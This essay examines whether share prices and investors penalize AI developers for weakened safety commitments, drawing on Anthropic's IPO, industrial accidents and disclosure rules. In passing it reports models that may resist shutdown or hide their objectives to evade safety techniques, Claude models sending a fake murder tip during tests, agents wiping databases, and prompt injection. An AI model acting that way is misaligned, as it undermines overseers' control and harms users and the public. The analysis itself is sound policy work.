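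*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examines AI incidents at five US financial firms and reports an average short-term abnormal loss of 21%. That is about sixteen times the 1.3% average loss after a chemical explosion, and it is difficult to believe as a typical effect. If the figure is an average across the firms, and four of them had lost 1.3% each, the fifth would have had to lose almost all of its value. Several must therefore have fallen very far, and a bank whose shares are collapsing usually has other problems. The firms with incidents did have weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy. They were also users of AI rather than developers of frontier models, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would treat OpenAI or Anthropic.

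### What investors paid for Anthropic

Private investors did not seem to lose interest in the leading developers after the summer's incidents. On 29 September, the day after news of the halted release, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its last private round. These were asking prices, however, and may not reflect what investors would pay.

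Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about the dangers of its technology. A US company that wants to list its shares must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risks.

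Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a draft, the company said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear but that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

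Prospectuses normally list many risks, and investors can't easily tell a sincere warning from a legal precaution. thezvi thought that Anthropic had played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. So the filing rules out complete ignorance among investors, but it does not show that they had quantified the risk.

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised to employees and others, which was about 55% more than in the last private round but 25% less than the $2 trillion discussed in early October. Worries about safety may explain part of the shortfall. But investors were also selling AI shares generally, because they doubted that more than $1 trillion of yearly spending on the technology would pay off soon enough. The Korea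 Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) quotes a portfolio manager who did not think investors saw anything inherently wrong with the company and attributed the fall in its shares to scepticism about the market.

Commentary on the shares was mostly about money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* names three risks that could determine where the price went next, none of them about safety: insiders selling their shares, competition from cheaper models that anyone can download, and a slowdown in data centre construction. One exception was Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, who told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models could prevent the developers from expanding. Noren's concern was also commercial, but it connected safety with future revenue. Investors would have to make the same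 connection for a safety warning to lower the price.

### Two days of safety news

Anthropic's first two weeks of trading included two pieces of safety news, one bad and one good. On 24 November a news report described fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that existing safeguards could not control the companies' unreleased models. On 30 November Anthropic announced its training delay.

| | 24 November | 30 November |
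|---|---|---|
| Safety news | Staff fears about unreleased models | Training delayed by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's shares | −6.5% | +15.9% |
| Nasdaq index | −1.5% | +1.45% |
| Difference | −5.0 points | +14.4 points |
| Other news | Doubts about AI spending; many new shares for the market to absorb | Entry into a major share index; talk of strong November revenue |

These figures are only weak evidence that investors punish bad safety news and reward caution even when nobody has been hurt, because Anthropic had almost no history of ordinary trading to compare them with. Press reports of its share price imply that its daily returns over the five sessions before 30 November had a standard deviation of roughly 8%. The difference on 24 November was therefore only 0.6 standard deviations and the one on 30 November was 1.8, both below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. That threshold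 is also unreliable with only five days of data.

The fall on 24 November is easy to explain without the report about staff. Anthropic's shares had also slipped the day before, even though the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributes the decline to doubts about AI and the large number of shares for sale.

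The rise on 30 November also had several possible causes. Funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares around that date, and EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) shows that the price had already gained about 11% on the previous trading day. Alphabet rose 7.4% on the day of the announcement, so investors were not buying only Anthropic. 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026) attributes Anthropic's rise to both greater trust in the company and bargain hunting after the earlier fall. By contrast, MarketBeat's automated alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, classed the delay as negative news because it could slow the company's products.

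The size of the rise also counts against the idea that investors were mainly rewarding safety. If all 14.4 points came from a lower risk of disaster, investors would have had to believe that a six-week delay cut the chance of losing the entire company by about 14 percentage points. Some may instead have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher cites, that the investors and suppliers who pay for AI development would not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of returns. Anthropic's shareholders tolerated this delay, or at least did not dislike it enough to stop the price from rising. A longer pause, or one that let a competitor overtake the company, would test their tolerance more.

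## What the industrial record predicts for AI developers

Anthropic's new shareholders have had to accept only one short delay. Industrial accidents provide a much longer record, but the implications for an AI developer that weakens its safeguards depend on which explanation of that record is right.

### What each explanation predicts

If investors price the risk correctly, weakening a safety commitment should change a developer's market value only if it changes expected profits, mainly through legal costs or sales. Suppose weaker safeguards save a developer $1 billion a year and add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm. If courts would make the developer pay for a tenth of that harm, its expected costs rise by $0.2 billion a year and its shares should gain. If it would have to pay for all of the harm, its expected costs rise by $2 billion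 a year and its shares should fall, even though the danger to the public is the same.

Lost sales can lower a company's share price even when nobody is in danger. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in products built on language models, mentions that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a promotional video for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error. The error injured no one, but it may have made investors doubt that Google could compete.

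If investors cannot see safety eroding, audits and published test results should matter. Gallagher describes a case in which outsiders could see that a model had improved but not whether anyone had tested the new version for danger. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. An auditor with access to Google's records could have checked whether the new version had been tested.

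An audit helps less if the developer cannot measure the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as intended, may decline as a result. An auditor who relied on the same measurements would be in the same position as NASA's external safety inspectors, who depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

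If people judge safety by outcomes, markets should do little to punish AI developers until an accident has victims and a clear culprit. Harmless incidents may reassure people, as near misses did in some experiments. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models sent the tip and filed visa forms during tests. Some readers will conclude that the models are hard to control, and others will conclude that the tests work.

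An AI accident may also have no clear culprit. If a criminal attacks a hospital with the help of a model that one company built and another sold as part of its own product, all three share the blame. Markets that judge companies by outcomes could then penalize them only weakly, even after serious harm.

### The argument for the analogy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) in the week that Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX. The group argues that technology executives probably mean what they say about safety, but that launch dates tempt them to take shortcuts, and shortcuts they meant to take once become habits. It adds that they are competing for a place in history as well as for profit. It concludes that voluntary commitments are not enough without a way to enforce them.

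Boeing, however, had a regulator that could ground its planes, and the company withheld information from it. The case supports the centre's account of how shortcuts spread, but it also shows that enforcement can fail when the regulator depends on the company for information.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's idea to AI products already on sale. Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent follows them. Companies know that language models are unreliable, yet they let agents act on untrusted text with less and less human supervision because doing so worked last time. Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, as NASA took its successful launches as evidence of safety.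 Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, asks whether anyone will care before such an attack causes real economic harm.

The danger is worse than NASA's in one respect, because an attacker can wait until many companies rely on the same agent, whereas the timing of cold weather had nothing to do with how much a launch mattered. A long run without attacks is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than 24 successful launches. However, Rehberger also mentions agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, and small failures like these give companies frequent chances to learn. He gives examples but no rates, so his essay can't show whether supervision is weakening faster than the models are improving.

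Hermle and Leicht argued in July 2024 that safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", and Gallagher believes this prediction has come true. They reasoned that frontier models need so much computing power that only large technology companies and other profit-seeking investors can pay for it. If one developer's promises get in the way of returns, its backers can fund a competitor instead. Hermle and Leicht also pointed out that Meta had no published safety policy at the time and that its AI business did not seem to suffer.

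Suppliers and investors are often the same companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also provide computing power or chips.

Hermle and Leicht accept that safety and profit often go together, since customers want reliable models. They expect developers to abandon the measures that cost money, most obviously a pause. But when Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competition, saying that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition would put pressure on a developer even if its investors were patient, so Anthropic's decision does not show that investors forced it.

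### The argument against it

Engineers could measure O-ring damage, but a safety framework is a document that a company can rewrite without changing how it works, or leave unchanged while its practices slip. Developers also revise their frameworks often, and 12 of them published or updated one in 2025. Suppose that in a given year 80% of developers whose practices are getting worse rewrite their policies, and so do 50% of the others. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer's practices were getting worse should raise that to 62% after a rewrite. Dropping a specific promise is stronger evidence than a rewrite alone, because it changes what the company allows itself to do, but even that can have a good reason, such as thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous.

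NASA and Thiokol launched Challenger despite the engineers' objections, but in 2026 OpenAI halted a release and Anthropic delayed training, although no market penalty had forced either to. These decisions count against the idea that developers always give way to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence of how developers would behave under greater pressure, because Anthropic's delay was short and OpenAI had just had a serious incident.

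AI developers also discuss the dangers of their products far more openly than Boeing discussed MCAS. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Unlike Thiokol's shareholders, investors who buy Anthropic's shares after hearing that know about the danger in general, though they don't know how well any particular safeguard works.

### Where AI developers differ from industrial firms

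Few frontier developers have a daily share price of their own. OpenAI was still raising money privately in the autumn. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, all have large businesses besides AI. Anthropic's price is the most informative, but it is extremely volatile. On the first day of trading, its shares fell almost 13%, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, a bigger drop than Thiokol's on the day Challenger broke apart.

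Investors also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Suppose ten developers have each worked for four years without one. Even if each developer's yearly risk were 7%, that record would still occur about one time in twenty. The early years are also poor evidence about today's models, which can do much more. A figure like Amodei's is therefore a judgement, and experience so far cannot refute an investor who puts the risk a hundred times lower.

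The people harmed by an AI failure may not be the developer's customers. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer has a strong reason to switch to another developer, so the market should discourage such failures. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger the public, most of whom have no contract with the developer to cancel.

Customers can even punish a developer for restricting how its models are used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic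 has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Although this was a political decision by one very large customer, and concerned how people use the models rather than how Anthropic tests them, it is a clearer case of a customer punishing Anthropic than anything that followed the change to its safety policy.

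An accident at one developer could also hurt all the others, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. Suppose four equally valuable developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost all four of them 20% of their value. If one halves its own risk, each of the four saves an average of 0.1% of its value a year, so the developer that pays for the whole improvement gets only a quarter of the benefit.

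Finally, the worst harms could exceed the value of any company, so shareholders would bear only part of them. Even a perfectly rational market would not mark down Anthropic relative to other investments for the risk of human extinction, and nobody would be left to penalize the company afterwards. Suppose an Anthropic share will pay $150 and a government bond $105 if humanity survives, and both will be worthless if it does not. The share is worth 43% more than the bond whether the chance of survival is 99% or 80%. Investors who fear extinction may see less point in saving, but they have no financial reason to prefer the bond.

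### What could bring the penalty forward

#### Liability

A developer as valuable as Anthropic could pay for a disaster costing $100 billion, so the prospect of damages could deter that kind of accident. It could not pay for a $15 trillion disaster, which is ten times Anthropic's value at its offer price, so the law would have to charge the developer for taking the risk rather than for causing the harm. If a lapse adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of that disaster, its expected harm is $15 billion. If regulators detect half of all lapses, the right penalty for each one they find is $30 billion, which Anthropic could afford because it is 2% of the company's value.

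Penalties under current law are far smaller. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million, one thirty-thousandth of the penalty in the example. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Gallagher points out that such laws let the companies decide what the framework contains. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks to replace them. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would further lower the expected cost of a lapse.

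The advocacy groups' lawsuit that Moran mentions could raise that cost if it succeeds. Securities law could also raise it, because companies can be liable for misleading investors in their filings. A false statement about safety in a filing could therefore cost a company money before anyone gets hurt. That gives companies a reason to be truthful, but also to promise less.

#### Insurance

Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they did with Texas oil drillers. But they could judge drillers by their safety records. Anthropic says insurers may lack the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and its prospectus, quoted by CBS News, warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough money to cover one.

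Compulsory insurance for smaller disasters might still be useful. Suppose a developer had to carry $10 billion of insurance, and its yearly chance of causing a loss of that size rose from 1% to 2%. A fair premium would rise from $100 million to $200 million. That increase is only about 0.1% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, so the premium alone would deter very little. But the insurer would have $10 billion at stake and a strong reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. If the insurer also had to publish the premium, investors would learn when a specialist thought the risk had risen.

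#### Disclosure and audits

Listed companies in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

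Incidents rarely changed what companies disclosed. In 1,049 cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them (9%). These figures probably overstate disclosure, because a general sentence about AI often counted.

More disclosure does not necessarily give investors more information. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Such warnings can lose their value, according to cybersecurity research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. After the US regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less closely related to later breaches. However, Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk. This suggests that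 some investors read the warnings, although the companies that disclose may differ in other ways.

Specific, dated reports would be more useful than general warnings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to Form 8-K, the notice that mine owners file after a danger order. Companies already have four days to report material cyber incidents this way. But the proposal's examples are systematic model failures, major outages, errors that affect many customers and the loss of access to another company's model. A near miss during testing or a withdrawn promise might not qualify, and a private company like OpenAI would not have to file. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. According to Stan, the White House now requires disclosure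 of unintended actions like those in Anthropic's report.

Independent audits can change behaviour when the results are published. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates after an audit made those differences public. An audit's value also depends on the standard it uses. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would easily pass an audit against the thinner framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. She suggests following financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules in law.

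### How large an effect to expect

The mining study gives the best available estimate of how a dated safety warning affects a share price before an accident. The table applies its two-day results to a developer worth $1.5 trillion. The last column shows how many independent warnings a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, assuming the share price normally varies by 3% a day.

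| Mine owners' filings | Average fall | Equivalent loss for the developer | Warnings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All danger orders | 0.41% | About $6 billion | About 840 |
| Coal mines only | 0.77% | About $12 billion | About 240 |
| First filing by a company with several | 2.02% | About $30 billion | About 35 |

A rewritten safety framework should affect share prices less than a danger order does, because no inspector has found a hazard and no work has to stop. A fall of between zero and 1% seems plausible. An independent auditor's first report of a serious fault might cause a fall of 2%. Researchers could not detect either effect from a single event, because only an abnormal fall of more than 8% would be statistically significant. Few developers are listed and their shares often move together, so it may take many years to collect enough events.

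A penalty too small to measure could still matter to managers. A $6 billion loss is almost a month of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate, and thousands of times the maximum fine under SB 53. It might deter a shortcut that gets a product out a few days earlier, but not one that decides which company leads the industry. Disclosure may also improve safety without pressure from investors, as it seems to have done at the mines.

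### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

An auditor might publish evidence of a serious fault that had hurt nobody and would bring no fine. If the developer's shares fell clearly, then did not react to later reports of the same facts, investors had probably lacked the information before. If the shares hardly moved after the first report, investors had either already priced in the danger or did not care about it without an accident.

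A change in the law would help separate those two possibilities. Suppose a court ruled that developers must pay for far more of the harm they cause, without revealing anything new about their safeguards. If investors had been pricing the risk correctly, the developers with the weakest safeguards should lose the most value. If investors could not tell which developers were careful, all of them should lose similar amounts. If investors think about accidents only after they happen, the ruling should have little effect on any developer's value.

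Two developers might also suffer the same failure with different luck, like the two plants with the faulty valve. Suppose a break-in by one company's AI agents did no damage, and a similar break-in by another company's agents shut down a hospital. If the second company lost more market value than the first, and the difference was much larger than its extra legal costs and lost business, that would point to outcome bias.

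Anthropic may provide another test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe. If the company ever weakens that promise, researchers will have both a date and a share price to examine, which they lacked in February 2026. If the price fell only after an audit showed that the safeguards themselves were weaker, that would suggest investors had cared about safety all along but could not judge it from a promise.
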